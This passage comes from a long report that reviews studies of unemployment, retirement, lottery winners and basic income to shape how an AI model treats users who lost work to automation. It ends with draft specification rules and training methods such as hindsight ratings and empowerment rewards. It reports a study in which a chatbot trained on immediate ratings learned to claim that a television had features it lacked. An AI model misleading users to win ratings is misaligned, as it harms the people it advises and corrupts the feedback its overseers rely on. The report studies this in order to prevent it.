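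In February 2021, when only the first group had begun work, Kasy and Lehner gave both groups a questionnaire based on Jahoda's list, with money worries added. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group averaged 0.68 and the second 0.57. The difference was clearest for money worries and for feeling recognised by others. People in the first group said their time was slightly better structured, but that difference could have been due to chance. They reported higher well-being overall, but no clear improvement in depression or anxiety. Only about 42 people answered these questions, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

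Unlike the camp experiment, this one can't separate the effects of work from those of money. Participants in the first group had about €390 a month more than those still waiting, and some of their gains may just have been relief at being able to pay their bills.

A year later, Kasy and Lehner compared both groups with long-term unemployed people in similar towns nearby, and most of the gains had lasted. Participants also rated their own social status higher. In February 2021, before its jobs began, the second group already rated its status higher than people in the other towns did. They had started training and knew a job was coming, which may have been enough to change how they saw themselves. But only about a third of the people in the comparison towns answered the survey, and they may not have been typical.

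An assistant can't guarantee the translator a job, but it could help her find unpaid work that other people depend on, such as interpreting at a clinic. Neither experiment measured whether unpaid work does as much good as paid work. The refugees who offered to work for nothing had already been paid for eight weeks, and their offer shows only that they wanted the work.

### Comparing retirees with workers

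Retired people have also stopped working, but most have a pension and nobody expects them to look for a job. If people need work itself, retirement should harm them as well.

In the sample used in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021), retired Americans scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than workers on a questionnaire about purpose, after allowing for age. Retirement may not have caused this difference. People often retire because they have fallen ill, lost a partner or stopped caring about their job, and any of these could lower their sense of purpose even if they kept working.

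Pension rules offer a way round this. Americans can first claim a reduced state pension at 62 and a full one at some point between 65 and 67, depending on when they were born. Many people retire on reaching one of these ages, and nobody can choose when to turn 62. If people's sense of purpose changes abruptly at that age, and nothing else happens to them then, the change must come from the people who retired because of the rule. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of retirement on those people by dividing one jump by the other:

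effect of retiring = change in average purpose at the pension age ÷ change in the share of people retired

In this study, reaching 62 raised the chance of being retired by 17 percentage points. If the average sense of purpose had risen by 0.05 standard deviations at the same age (an invented figure), the effect of retiring would be 0.05 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.29 standard deviations.

Yemiscigil and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method to 8,113 people, using both pension ages and following the same people for up to eight years. Retirement raised their sense of purpose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.57, so the direction is more certain than the size. The estimated gain was 0.37 in the first four years and 0.20 after that, though the later gain could have been zero. Americans also get public health insurance at 65, which might itself make them feel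 better, but this can't explain a change at 62.

The result applies to people who retired because they had reached a pension age. Those who did so at 62 were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been very satisfied with their jobs, 36% less likely to have a degree and 48% less likely to have above-average earnings. Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that the benefit went mainly to poorer people leaving jobs they disliked. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is based on who retired at 62 rather than on a direct comparison of how much different groups gained. The study also excluded anyone who reported being unemployed, so it can't show what happens to people whose employers force them out.

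In *Mental Retirement*, Rohwedder and Willis (2010) used differences in pension ages to study memory among people in their early sixties in the United States, England and continental Europe. They concluded that early retirement made people worse at remembering lists of words, perhaps because retired people use their minds less, or because workers who expect to retire soon stop trying to learn. Bingley and Martinello (2013) objected that countries with later pension ages also tended to have better-educated older people, and that education helps memory in old age. Much of the effect disappeared once they accounted for schooling. An assistant therefore shouldn't warn a user that her memory will fail if she stops working.

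### Choosing to stop

Whether people chose to retire seems to matter a good deal. Bonsang and Klein (2012) found that Germans who retired voluntarily became less satisfied with their income and more satisfied with their free time, and these changes roughly cancelled out. People who retired against their will fared worse.

What the job meant to them also matters. In interviews for *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability*, a former nurse found it odd not to be a nurse any more, and another retiree complained of being "JUST retired". A third, who had disliked the job for years and done it for the money, hadn't lost much. These are only a few people, but their accounts fit the finding that the people who retired at 62 had often been unhappy at work.

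Retiring gradually may be easier than stopping all at once. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found that those who had partly retired reported as much purpose as those still working, while the fully retired reported less. But the survey compared different people at one point in time, and those with a strong sense of purpose may be keener to keep working a little. Pension-age studies try to avoid this problem.

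The translator didn't choose to work less, and she is nearly twenty years too young for a pension, although the few drafts she still gets each month make her look partly retired.

### From unemployed to retired

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) is the retirement study most relevant to her. It uses a German survey that asks the same people every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and examines how those ratings changed when people stopped calling themselves unemployed and started calling themselves retired.

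In the 2011 version of the study, 696 people had been unemployed for at least two years before they retired. Their average satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 in the year they retired, and stayed up. People who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a journalist who puts the gain at about twice what newlyweds experience.

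Little else in these people's lives changed when they retired. They were at home both before and after. Their household income, adjusted for family size, rose by about 6%, and they felt slightly healthier. Allowing for these and other changes, people who had been unemployed gained more from retiring than people who had been working. Many had little choice about when to retire, because German rules required unemployed people on means-tested benefits to claim a pension as soon as they qualified. Hetschko and colleagues found that the gain was even larger when retirement was imposed in this way, which makes it less likely that people retired because they were already becoming happier.

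Their explanation is that people judge their lives against what others expect of someone like them. Society expects people of working age to have a job, so an unemployed person of 59 falls short. When that person becomes a pensioner at 60, they meet society's expectations even if their routine stays the same, because pensioners aren't expected to work.

An earlier German study by Knabe and colleagues (2010) helps to explain how this can happen without any change in people's days. In that study, long-term unemployed people felt about as good over a day as people with jobs. They were sadder than employed people when doing similar things, but they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. Even so, they were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. A displaced user could likewise tell an assistant about a pleasant afternoon in the garden and still feel like a failure.

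Other research also suggests that unemployment hurts partly because people are expected to work. Clark (2003) found that the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people in Britain was smaller in regions with higher unemployment. Stutzer and Lalive (2004) found a smaller gap in parts of Switzerland where voters seemed to have a weaker work ethic. The translator may feel less ashamed of losing her work if AI takes work from most of the translators she knows, but she would also face more competition for whatever work is left.

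Hetschko and colleagues go further in the 2011 version, calling failure to meet this expectation "solely responsible" for the lasting loss of well-being. They argue that Jahoda's time structure and social contact can't matter much in the long run, because people recovered when they retired, even though they regained neither. In VoxEU's *how retiring makes unemployed happier*, they say more cautiously that the loss of identity seems to be the major part of the harm.

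The cautious version is easier to defend because retiring also frees people from rejections, job centre appointments and worry about whether they will ever work again, and a pension is more secure than a benefit that officials can cut. People who had been looking for work just before they retired did seem to gain more, though the estimate is imprecise. But Germany exempted many unemployed people over 58 from having to accept jobs, so escaping the job centre can't explain the whole gain. Among people with no earlier long spell of unemployment, men who retired from unemployment gained about 0.4 points more than those who retired from work, while women gained almost nothing extra. That fits a society that expects men in particular to have a job, but it means the central result may not apply to the translator.

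Hetschko and colleagues close by suggesting that hope keeps unemployed people unhappy, because as long as they might find work, they go on comparing themselves with people who have it. It would still be a mistake for an assistant to encourage a 46-year-old to think of herself as retired. She would still have rent to pay, and it probably wouldn't make her happier. The Germans in the study had a pension office and the people around them to confirm that they were retired, while she would have only a chatbot's word for it. But an assistant can avoid adding to the shame by not treating a new job as the only respectable outcome, and by not answering news of a lost client with a cheerful plan to get her "back on track".

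### What to ask her first

None of these studies followed people who had lost their work to AI. The evidence on unemployment should apply best to laid-off employees, who lose the whole job at once. It applies less well to the translator, whose work shrank over months and hasn't quite gone, and least well to people who still have a job but now only check an assistant's drafts. They still have a salary and colleagues, but they may have lost some of the standing that came with doing the work themselves. The retirement studies mostly concern people around 60 with a pension. They show that some people are better off without their jobs, but not that a 46-year-old with a mortgage would be.

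The findings suggest that when a user who has lost work to automation asks "What do I do now?", an assistant should usually ask first how long she can pay the rent, even though the studies disagree about how much money matters to well-being. People who retired happily had an income, and lottery winners are a better test of how people live when money is no longer a worry.

If a displaced user gives any sign that she is unwell, such as saying that she hasn't slept properly for weeks or can't see the point of anything, the assistant should ask about that and suggest a doctor before it discusses money. Perhaps a third of unemployed people have psychological problems, so an assistant that talks to many displaced users will often talk to someone who does. But it shouldn't assume a user is depressed just because she has lost work, since most unemployed people aren't.

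After that, the most useful question is probably who still counts on her. The refugees felt more valuable to their families, the participants in Marienthal felt more recognised, and the unemployed Germans felt better once nobody expected them to work. The three studies measured different things, but all concern a person's standing with other people. "Is there anyone you'd like to be useful to?" is much easier to answer than "What gives your life meaning?", and may lead to the same answer.

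Companionship matters most for users who had colleagues, so the assistant should ask a laid-off office worker about it sooner than it would ask a freelancer. Helping users structure their time can wait, even though the assistant can write a daily timetable in seconds, because neither experiment found clear evidence that structure was what helped. Unemployed people who structure their time well tend to feel better, but feeling better may also make it easier to keep to a timetable.

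The assistant shouldn't ask all of this at once, or assume the answer will be sad. A 63-year-old translator who has disliked translating pump manuals for years may be relieved that the agency has stopped sending her work. Accurate information about when she can claim her pension, and how much she would lose by claiming it early, might help her more than any question about purpose.

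## What lottery winners show about life without the need to work

Lottery winners are often in mid-career, and the money arrives without warning. Pensioners can also live without a wage, but most are over 60 and many have planned for years to stop working. Lotteries also help isolate the effect of money, because among people who hold the same number of tickets in the same draw, only chance decides how much each person wins. Comparing rich people with poor people can't isolate that effect, because they differ in schooling, health and much else.

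The best studies therefore compare winners with other players, not with the general public. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, did this with three Swedish lotteries. In a monthly subscription lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 people of the same age and sex who had held the same number of tickets that month and won nothing. In another lottery, players who won a place on a morning television show drew a second ticket on the show, so the researchers compared guests who had faced the same set of prizes. The third lottery gave prizes instead of interest on savings accounts. About half of all Swedes held such an account in the late 1980s, so these players weren't an unusual group of gamblers.

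### Twenty-two winners in 1978

The most famous study of lottery winners, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), compared 22 winners with 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Everyone rated their past, present and expected happiness, and how much they enjoyed everyday pleasures such as talking with a friend. The winners weren't significantly happier than the people who hadn't won, and they enjoyed the everyday pleasures less.

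Many people have concluded that a big win can't make anyone happier. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident*, for example, asks whether a lottery can buy happiness and answers "No" based on this study.

But the study was far too small to show that. With 22 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.6 standard deviations. Paul and Moser found a gap in distress of 0.51 standard deviations between unemployed and employed people. Winning could have raised happiness by that much, and a study of this size could easily have missed it. Brickman and colleagues also relied on people's memories of how happy they had been before.

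### Swedish winners 5 to 22 years later

*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) had a much larger sample and a much longer follow-up. It surveyed Swedish lottery players in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after their draws. *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* (Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist, 2020) used the same survey and describes its methods. Of the 4,820 people contacted, 3,344 replied. Prizes ranged from nothing to almost $1.6 million after tax. The invitation didn't mention the lottery, so that people wouldn't answer as "lottery winners". People who had won more were no more or less likely to reply.

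People who had won more money were more satisfied with their lives, but it had no clear effect on their happiness or mental health. According to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, one question asked how satisfied people were with life "all in all", and another asked how happy they were on a scale from 0 to 10. The mental health index covered anxiety, sleep and concentration, as well as whether people felt important and able to solve everyday problems.

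When people rate their satisfaction, they may think about circumstances such as whether they have paid off the mortgage, but they may think more about their mood when they rate their happiness. Knabe and colleagues found a similar difference among long-term unemployed Germans, whose satisfaction with life suffered much more than their daily mood. Money seems to raise satisfaction, which unemployment lowers, but it doesn't seem to improve mood much.

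Östling and colleagues also asked winners about smoking, drinking, exercise, diet and general health. On average, people who had won a lot reported noticeably the same habits and health as people who had won little. For every $100,000 won, the researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.05 standard deviations in any of these measures.

### Whether winners stop working

Surveys of winners suggest that most keep their jobs. *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, 2004) analysed answers from 117 people in Ohio and Iowa who had won an average of $3.63 million before tax. Of these, 85.5% had kept working or returned to work, and 63% still worked full time for the same employer. About one in ten had started a business. A 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million described the win as "just a bonus that came my way".

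Arvey and colleagues also measured *work centrality*, how important work is in a person's life. For example, they asked whether people agreed that "life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work". Winners of very large sums were much less likely to quit if they scored high. Among those who had won little, the score made no difference, presumably because they couldn't afford to quit.

Only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it, and just 17 people in the final sample had stopped working. Nobody had asked them before they won how important work was to them, so some of those 17 may have decided it was unimportant only after they stopped. Results also varied widely in earlier surveys by Kaplan, which Arvey and colleagues cite. In one, 11% of winners quit work, and in another, nearly 80% of people who had won $1 million did.

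Tax records avoid the bias that arises when only some winners answer a survey. Cesarini and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish players aged 21 to 64. They estimate that a prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by 5.5% of the average, and that the reduction lasted more than ten years. These winners worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and the share in work fell by two percentage points, even though the prize was worth nearly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation, and they earned slightly less from self-employment, so few seem to have used the money to start the work they had always wanted to do.

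According to *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery*, Dutch winners similarly cut their hours but seldom left work, and those who cut back were mostly young single people without children.

American winners seem to cut back on work more than Swedish winners do. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used the tax records of 90,731 people who had won at least $30,000. For each extra $100 of wealth, households earned about $2.30 less a year, roughly twice the Swedish figure.

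To compare a lump sum with a yearly income, Golosov and colleagues work out what it would pay if the winner spread it evenly over the rest of their life:

yearly income = L × [r ÷ (1 + r)] ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−(81 − age)]

Here L is the prize after tax, r is an interest rate of 2.5%, and the money runs out at age 80. A $100,000 prize would give the 46-year-old translator about $4,200 a year. Golosov and colleagues estimate that a household earns 50 cents less for each extra dollar of such income, so hers would earn about $2,100 less a year. Her household would also pay about 10 cents less tax on its earnings for each extra dollar, leaving 60 cents for extra spending.

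Households with higher incomes gave up more earnings per dollar won than poorer ones. Poorer households probably had more that they needed to buy, which could explain the difference even if people work only because they have to and those in the worst jobs are the keenest to leave.

Most of these wins were modest. The median prize in the American data raised a person's wealth by about $44,000, which is not enough to retire early. The tax records are therefore strong evidence about what people do with a bit more money, while Arvey's small survey is weaker evidence about people who could have stopped working.

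### A thousand dollars a month

A guaranteed income is closer than a jackpot to what governments might offer people who lose work to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed the largest American trial of one because he thinks people may need a basic income if AI takes over their work. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, through the research organisation OpenResearch.

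*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studies a kind of lottery that gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions on how they used it. Another 2,000 people got $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and the larger payment raised its recipients' household income by about 40%.

People who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the others, and the share who were employed was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, participants' incomes were about $1,800 a year lower than they would otherwise have been.

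Participants also recorded their days in a phone app. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and a little of it on travel other than commuting. They didn't spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. They became more interested in starting a business, but Vivalt and colleagues found no clear increase in the number who did. People in their twenties may have studied more, but the estimate is imprecise. An assistant that expects users to fill their free time with courses and projects would probably be wrong about most of them, and there is nothing wrong with using that time for leisure.

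The payments made people feel better in the first year. By the second year the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and by the end it had disappeared. Stress and mental health followed the same pattern. Vivalt and colleagues connect this to the *hedonic treadmill*, the idea that people get used to better circumstances and return to about their old level of happiness. That idea comes partly from Brickman's study, which was small, but it may still be right in some cases. The Swedish winners were more satisfied with their lives many years later, so people don't get used to every improvement.

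One difference is that the Swedes could keep their winnings, while the Americans knew their payments would stop. The Americans also spent nearly all the money as it came, and ended the trial with no more savings than the control group. But a German trial also stopped paying after three years and had better results. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, found that €1,200 a month improved people's mental health and well-being. Recipients also felt more autonomous, slept better and spent more time with friends. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found that recipients were no less likely to have a job.

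The two trials recruited different people. According to Frankfurt School (2025), a German business school, the German participants all had jobs and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, so the payment raised their income by 46% to 109%. Only 58% of the American participants had a job, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research. Money may do more for someone who already has a job and can now refuse bad shifts than for someone still looking for one, but neither trial tested this directly.

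Vivalt and colleagues also report that people who got the $1,000 came to value work more and to think worse of those who don't work. Hetschko and colleagues argue that unemployed people suffer partly because others expect them to have a job. A guaranteed income wouldn't necessarily weaken that expectation.

### Why a displaced user is in a different position

A lottery winner who keeps working doesn't need the job, whereas the translator needs the work and has lost most of it. She also had no say in this, and people who choose to stop working tend to fare better than those who are forced out.

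A lottery winner who quits can still tell people what they used to do and that they no longer have to do it. Nobody has decided that a machine does their job better. If they get bored, they can probably return to the same trade at about the same pay. A translator can't do that if her agency now pays her only to correct machine translations.

A lottery win also changes only the winner's wealth and leaves wages and prices the same, which is why Golosov and colleagues value lotteries for research. Automation can lower the wages of a whole trade at once, and it could also change what people expect of each other. A winner who stops working at 46 might feel lonely or lucky because their friends are still at work all day. If most people stopped working, there would be more company during the day, but perhaps less agreement about what anyone should be doing. Neither a lottery nor a trial that pays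 1,000 people scattered across two states can test that. These studies therefore provide little evidence for or against Bostrom's worry about a world in which nobody's effort is needed.

Even the Swedish results on well-being are weak evidence about people who gave up work, because so few did. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that a $100,000 prize led about 1.4 in 100 people to stop working. If stopping lowered each person's well-being by half a standard deviation, roughly the whole gap between unemployed and employed people, the average for all winners would fall by only 0.007 standard deviations. The health survey of the same players had a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations for each $100,000, so a fall of that size would have been too small for the survey to detect. Comparing winners who quit with those who kept working wouldn't settle the matter either, because people who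 expect to enjoy their free time are more likely to quit.

The studies support the narrower claim that not needing to work doesn't by itself make people miserable. Swedes who had won large sums were more satisfied with their lives years later, and their mental health was no worse. Most winners also kept doing some work when they could have done less, so people don't seem to need the threat of poverty to work.

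These findings matter for an assistant mainly when the user doesn't need money. Suppose the translator inherits enough to live on and asks whether she will cope without a job. The assistant could tell her that most people who come into money do, and that many keep working, sometimes for fewer hours. It could also ask how much of her life the work had taken up, since that seems to influence what winners do when they can afford to choose. If she has no inheritance and only two months' savings, stories about contented lottery winners would be tactless, and help working out how to pay the rent would be more useful.

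## How the behaviour could be written down and trained

A developer can't write a reply for every user whose work has been automated, because they need different kinds of help. One translator may have two months' savings and need help paying the rent, while another needs to finish a chapter by Friday. The developer can instead put a general rule in its specification and train the assistant to follow it.

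### What a reply should depend on

Five things should affect how an assistant responds to a displaced user.

| What the assistant may know | How it should affect the reply |
|---|---|
| What the user asked for | If they asked for a result, give them the result |
| Whether they have said they want to learn or keep a skill | If so, leave part of the work to them |
| Whether the skill still has a use | Tell them if they ask, or if they are about to give up something that would be hard to get back |
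| Signs of distress or money trouble | Deal with these before skills or purpose |
| Whether an employer provides the assistant | Keep to the employer's limits, but tell the user when a subject is off limits |

The assistant should give the most weight to the user's own words, which are usually its best evidence. It should be less confident about whether a skill still has a use, since Ford's managers got that wrong about their own company. These considerations sometimes conflict. If the translator pastes in a chapter and adds that she hasn't slept properly for weeks, the assistant should ask how she is but still return the chapter, because a missed deadline would add to her troubles.

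### A short rule and three replies

Specifications are already long. The 2026 revision of Claude's constitution has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026). A rule for displaced users would probably get no more than a paragraph, such as this one:

> When a user asks for a result, give them the whole result without adding a lesson. If they ask to learn, or have said they want to keep a skill, leave part of the work to them and help less as they improve. If they are about to give up something that would be hard to get back, say so once, then help with whatever they decide. If they seem unwell or short of money, deal with that before skills or purpose. When they ask what to do next, give them options and reasons, include options that don't benefit the company that made you, and leave the choice to them. Be truthful about AI's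 part in the loss of their work. Keep to an employer's limits, but tell its staff when a subject is off limits, and never deceive them.

If the translator writes "Translate this for me", the assistant returns the translated chapter. It can add a note such as "The original uses 'seal' on page 2 and 'gasket' on page 5 for the same part. I've used 'seal' throughout. Could you check that against the drawing?" This way, the assistant helps her check the draft without commenting on her skills.

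The assistant's answer to "Should I keep my skill up?" depends on what the user has already told it. It could reply to a translator: "In March you said you'd hate to lose your French. If that's still true, you could try translating a page a month without me and comparing it with your old work. I wouldn't count on this for income, because the agency now pays you mostly for corrections. If you need those hours for paid work, that's a good reason to stop practising."

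When she asks "What do I do now?", it could reply, "I'm sorry, that's a lot to lose after twenty years. How long can you cover the rent? If it's only a couple of months, I'd look first for work that uses what you know about pumps, such as checking safety instructions for a manufacturer. A translators' association may know who is still hiring and whether anyone is challenging the new rates. If you have longer, I'd like to know which parts of the job you'd miss."

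The rule fails for the agency's new recruit. Suppose he pastes every machine draft into the assistant and asks it to find the mistakes. He has never said he wants to learn, because he thinks he is learning already. The assistant finds the mistakes each time, as the rule requires. Three years later, he still can't spot a valve marked "closed" that should be open, although the agency pays him to catch such mistakes. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* presents a model in which this can happen even when no one has a bad incentive.

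A developer could tell the assistant to offer explanations to beginners. But a beginner's pasted draft looks much like an expert's, so some experts would get an offer they find insulting. A single offer in a user's first week is probably still worth making. The agency could also solve much of the problem by telling the assistant which staff are trainees.

### "Did you take my job?"

A displaced translator may well ask the assistant whether it took her job. "I'm only a tool, so I can't take anyone's job" would be evasive, because her agency uses a similar tool for work it used to give her. "Yes, and I'm so sorry" would claim too much, because the assistant usually can't see which system the agency uses or why the agency cut her work, and some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

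A more honest reply would be: "Partly, I think. You've told me the agency now drafts its manuals with AI, and systems like me can do that work. I don't know whether it uses the same one you're talking to. People at the agency decided to do that, and they decided what to pay you for corrections. The company that makes me earns money when businesses use AI this way, so you may want to keep that in mind when I suggest what to do next. Did they give you a reason?"

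The assistant should ask the question at the end because the best advice depends on the cause. If it knows that the agency uses the same model, it should tell her. If she asks how it learned to translate, it should say that its training text probably included a great many human translations and that it can't tell whether hers were among them.

She may not want all of this at once. If she is upset, the assistant could give her the first two sentences, ask how she is, and leave the rest until she wants to know more.

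### When the agency wants her to train its system

Suppose the agency gives its translators an assistant and instructs it to ask them why they made each correction. The agency plans to use the explanations to train a system that will correct drafts without the translators.

Employers have long asked departing staff to write handover notes or train a successor, and Ford's veterans now reprogram some of its AI tools. The assistant therefore has no general reason to refuse to help with this kind of handover. But the translator's explanations could take away the little work she has left. If she knew what they were for, she might ask for a fee, or look for another customer before she handed them over.

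The assistant's response should depend on what the agency wants it to tell her. If the agency is open about the plan, the assistant can collect the explanations. If the agency wants to keep the plan confidential, the assistant can decline to discuss it but shouldn't deny that it exists. It could say, "I can't discuss how the agency will use these. You may want to ask your manager before you go on." If the agency tells it to say that the explanations are for her professional development, it should refuse, because it would be using a lie to get something valuable from her.

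The agency might object that "I can't discuss that" gives the plan away. The reply may well make her suspicious, but an employer that can't tolerate even suspicion is relying on its staff being deceived.

She might also ask the assistant whether she should cooperate. If the agency has limited it to translation, it should tell her it can't advise her on this, so she knows to ask a colleague, a union or a lawyer.

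*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which an assistant that learns to help its user can leave a bystander with less power to affect what happens. The translator uses the agency's assistant, but the agency decides what the assistant is for, so she may be closer to the bystander than to the user.

### The usual way to train an assistant

An assistant won't follow a rule just because its developer has written it down. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the assistant writes many replies, and training makes it favour those that a preference model scores highly. More exactly, training tries to maximise the average of

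r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the user's request, y is the reply and r is the preference model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant now gives that reply, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this stage of training. The second term penalises the assistant for drifting from the starting model. For example, if training has made a reply twice as likely, the penalty is about 0.7β. Without it, the assistant could learn to write strange replies that the preference model happens to score highly.

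A person who rates a reply immediately can see the value of a finished chapter, but the value of a hint may not appear for months. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding single replies teaches assistants to answer directly even when asking a question first would get the user a better result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who rate advice have to guess how it will turn out, and that the reply itself can make them too optimistic. Raters are often not the users, so they will never have to do the task alone. Liu and colleagues want developers to train assistants to build people's long-term competence as well as complete tasks.

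Such ratings mislead when the translator has asked to learn, but not when she asks for a chapter by Friday, because then she wants a finished chapter.

### Adding later skill to the score

Suppose she is learning to program and asks for help with her script for finding inconsistent part names. The assistant could write the whole script or give her a hint and let her try. A developer could score each reply by adding her rating now to her unassisted skill later, multiplied by a weight w:

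total = rating now + w × later skill

With invented numbers, the totals look like this:

| | Rating now | Later skill | Total if w = 0 | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole script | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Hint, then her own attempt | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.50 |

The totals are equal when 0.9 + 0.5w = 0.7 + 0.8w, which gives w = 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. Training favours the hint only when w is higher than that, which means later skill makes up more than 40% of the combined weight. In this case, a small bonus for teaching would not change which response training favours.

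The penalty for drifting from the starting model can raise this threshold. If that model rarely gives hints, training it to give them will increase the penalty. With an extra penalty of 0.06 for the hint, w would have to exceed about 0.87.

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose something similar, with critical thinking as one of several rewards in training. A single weight can't suit everyone, though. If w is 1 for all requests, the assistant may learn to give hints even to the translator with a deadline. A developer could build part of the written rule into the score by making the weight depend on the conversation, with w close to 0 when someone wants only a result and higher when they have asked to learn.

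The developer would also need to measure users' later skill, which means finding them again and testing them without the assistant. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) offers a quicker substitute for such tests in driving. It describes a system that shares the controls with a learner in a driving simulator. For each situation on the road, the system estimates how much better the learner would do with help than without it. A small gap means the situation is too easy or too hard to teach much. The system chooses actions by a weighted sum of this gap, called "learnability", and good driving, and helps less where there is more to learn.

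In tests with 60 people on racing and parallel parking, learners who practised with this system improved their unassisted driving up to seven times as much as those with standard shared control, and had half as many collisions as those who practised alone. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 33 people learned simulated drone racing. Those whose AI coach was trained to step back when a mistake would teach them something finished with faster laps and fewer failures than those with other AI coaches.

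These results come from real learners, but they all wanted to learn, and a simulated crash harms no one. A driver also finds out within seconds whether a turn went well, while an error in a pump manual may go unnoticed for years. And someone who can do much more with help than without it could learn something, but she may not want to.

### Asking for the rating later

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. In the shopping version, only the chatbot could see the table of products. When they trained it on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. The chatbot had learned to say, for example, that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

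To correct this, they simulated what happens next. After the customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a language model works out whether the product meets the customer's needs. The rater learns the outcome before judging the conversation. Training then favours advice that turned out well and rewards the chatbot less for making people optimistic.

The ratings used in training came from a language model, but Liang and colleagues also tested the finished shopping chatbots on 200 people. Straight after the conversation, people gave the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5, and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their needs, they gave the first chatbot 2.65 and the second 3.71. People regretted their decision 64% of the time with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. So immediate ratings were almost the same for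 a chatbot that misled people and one that served them well.

A developer could apply the method to the translator by simulating her life a year after each kind of reply and asking a rater which reply she would be glad of. This would be close to training for reflective endorsement. But the simulation would have to guess how fast her French would fade, which can't be looked up the way a television's resolution can. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the simulation don't give the assistant a reason to mislead anyone. Such errors could still teach it the wrong habit, though. If the simulation assumed that unused skills vanish in six months, the assistant would learn to press lessons on people who only want the result. It would learn never to mention practice if the simulation assumed that people always come to terms with what they have lost.

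### Scoring the whole conversation

Wu and colleagues score a reply by how the conversation is likely to go after it. For each possible reply, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. A program then scores the whole conversation on whether it achieved the user's goal and how engaging it was, with a penalty for length. The reply's score is the average over several of these simulated conversations.

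In a study with 201 people who wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent was 10.4% lower with the model trained this way than with the model it was based on. Participants liked being asked things they hadn't thought of, though one complained about having to repeat information.

A model trained this way might ask a translator too many questions. On a separate test, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. "Translate this for me" is usually clear, but a model like this might still ask the translator what tone she wants.

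The score doesn't measure what users can do afterwards. A developer could add a term for it, but the recruit loses his chance to learn over hundreds of conversations, and Wu and colleagues found that simulating two turns ahead best balanced benefit against computation. The penalty for length would also lower the score of a patient lesson.

### Raising the user's power to act

An assistant could also try to leave people able to do more, without guessing what they want. *Empowerment* is a mathematical measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In simple cases it is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could reach. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add it to an assistant's ordinary reward:

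reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

In one simulation, a person was trapped on a grid by blocks that a robot could move. When the robot chose between two possible destinations that included the real one, the person always reached it. When the real one was missing, the person reached it only 55% of the time. When the robot instead tried to raise the person's empowerment, the person always reached the destination but needed more steps. Raising empowerment is attractive for displaced users because an assistant often can't tell what they would endorse on reflection.

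Du and colleagues then had 20 people play a game of landing a spacecraft with a computer's help. The researchers used a rough substitute for empowerment because the real measure takes too long to compute. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowering assistant and 17% with an ordinary one. But when the weight c was too high, the assistant concentrated on hovering and could stop the player from landing. An assistant that overvalued the translator's options might likewise keep suggesting courses and careers after she had chosen one.

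Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to an assistant that completes programmers' code. They define empowerment as

I(a; F | s)

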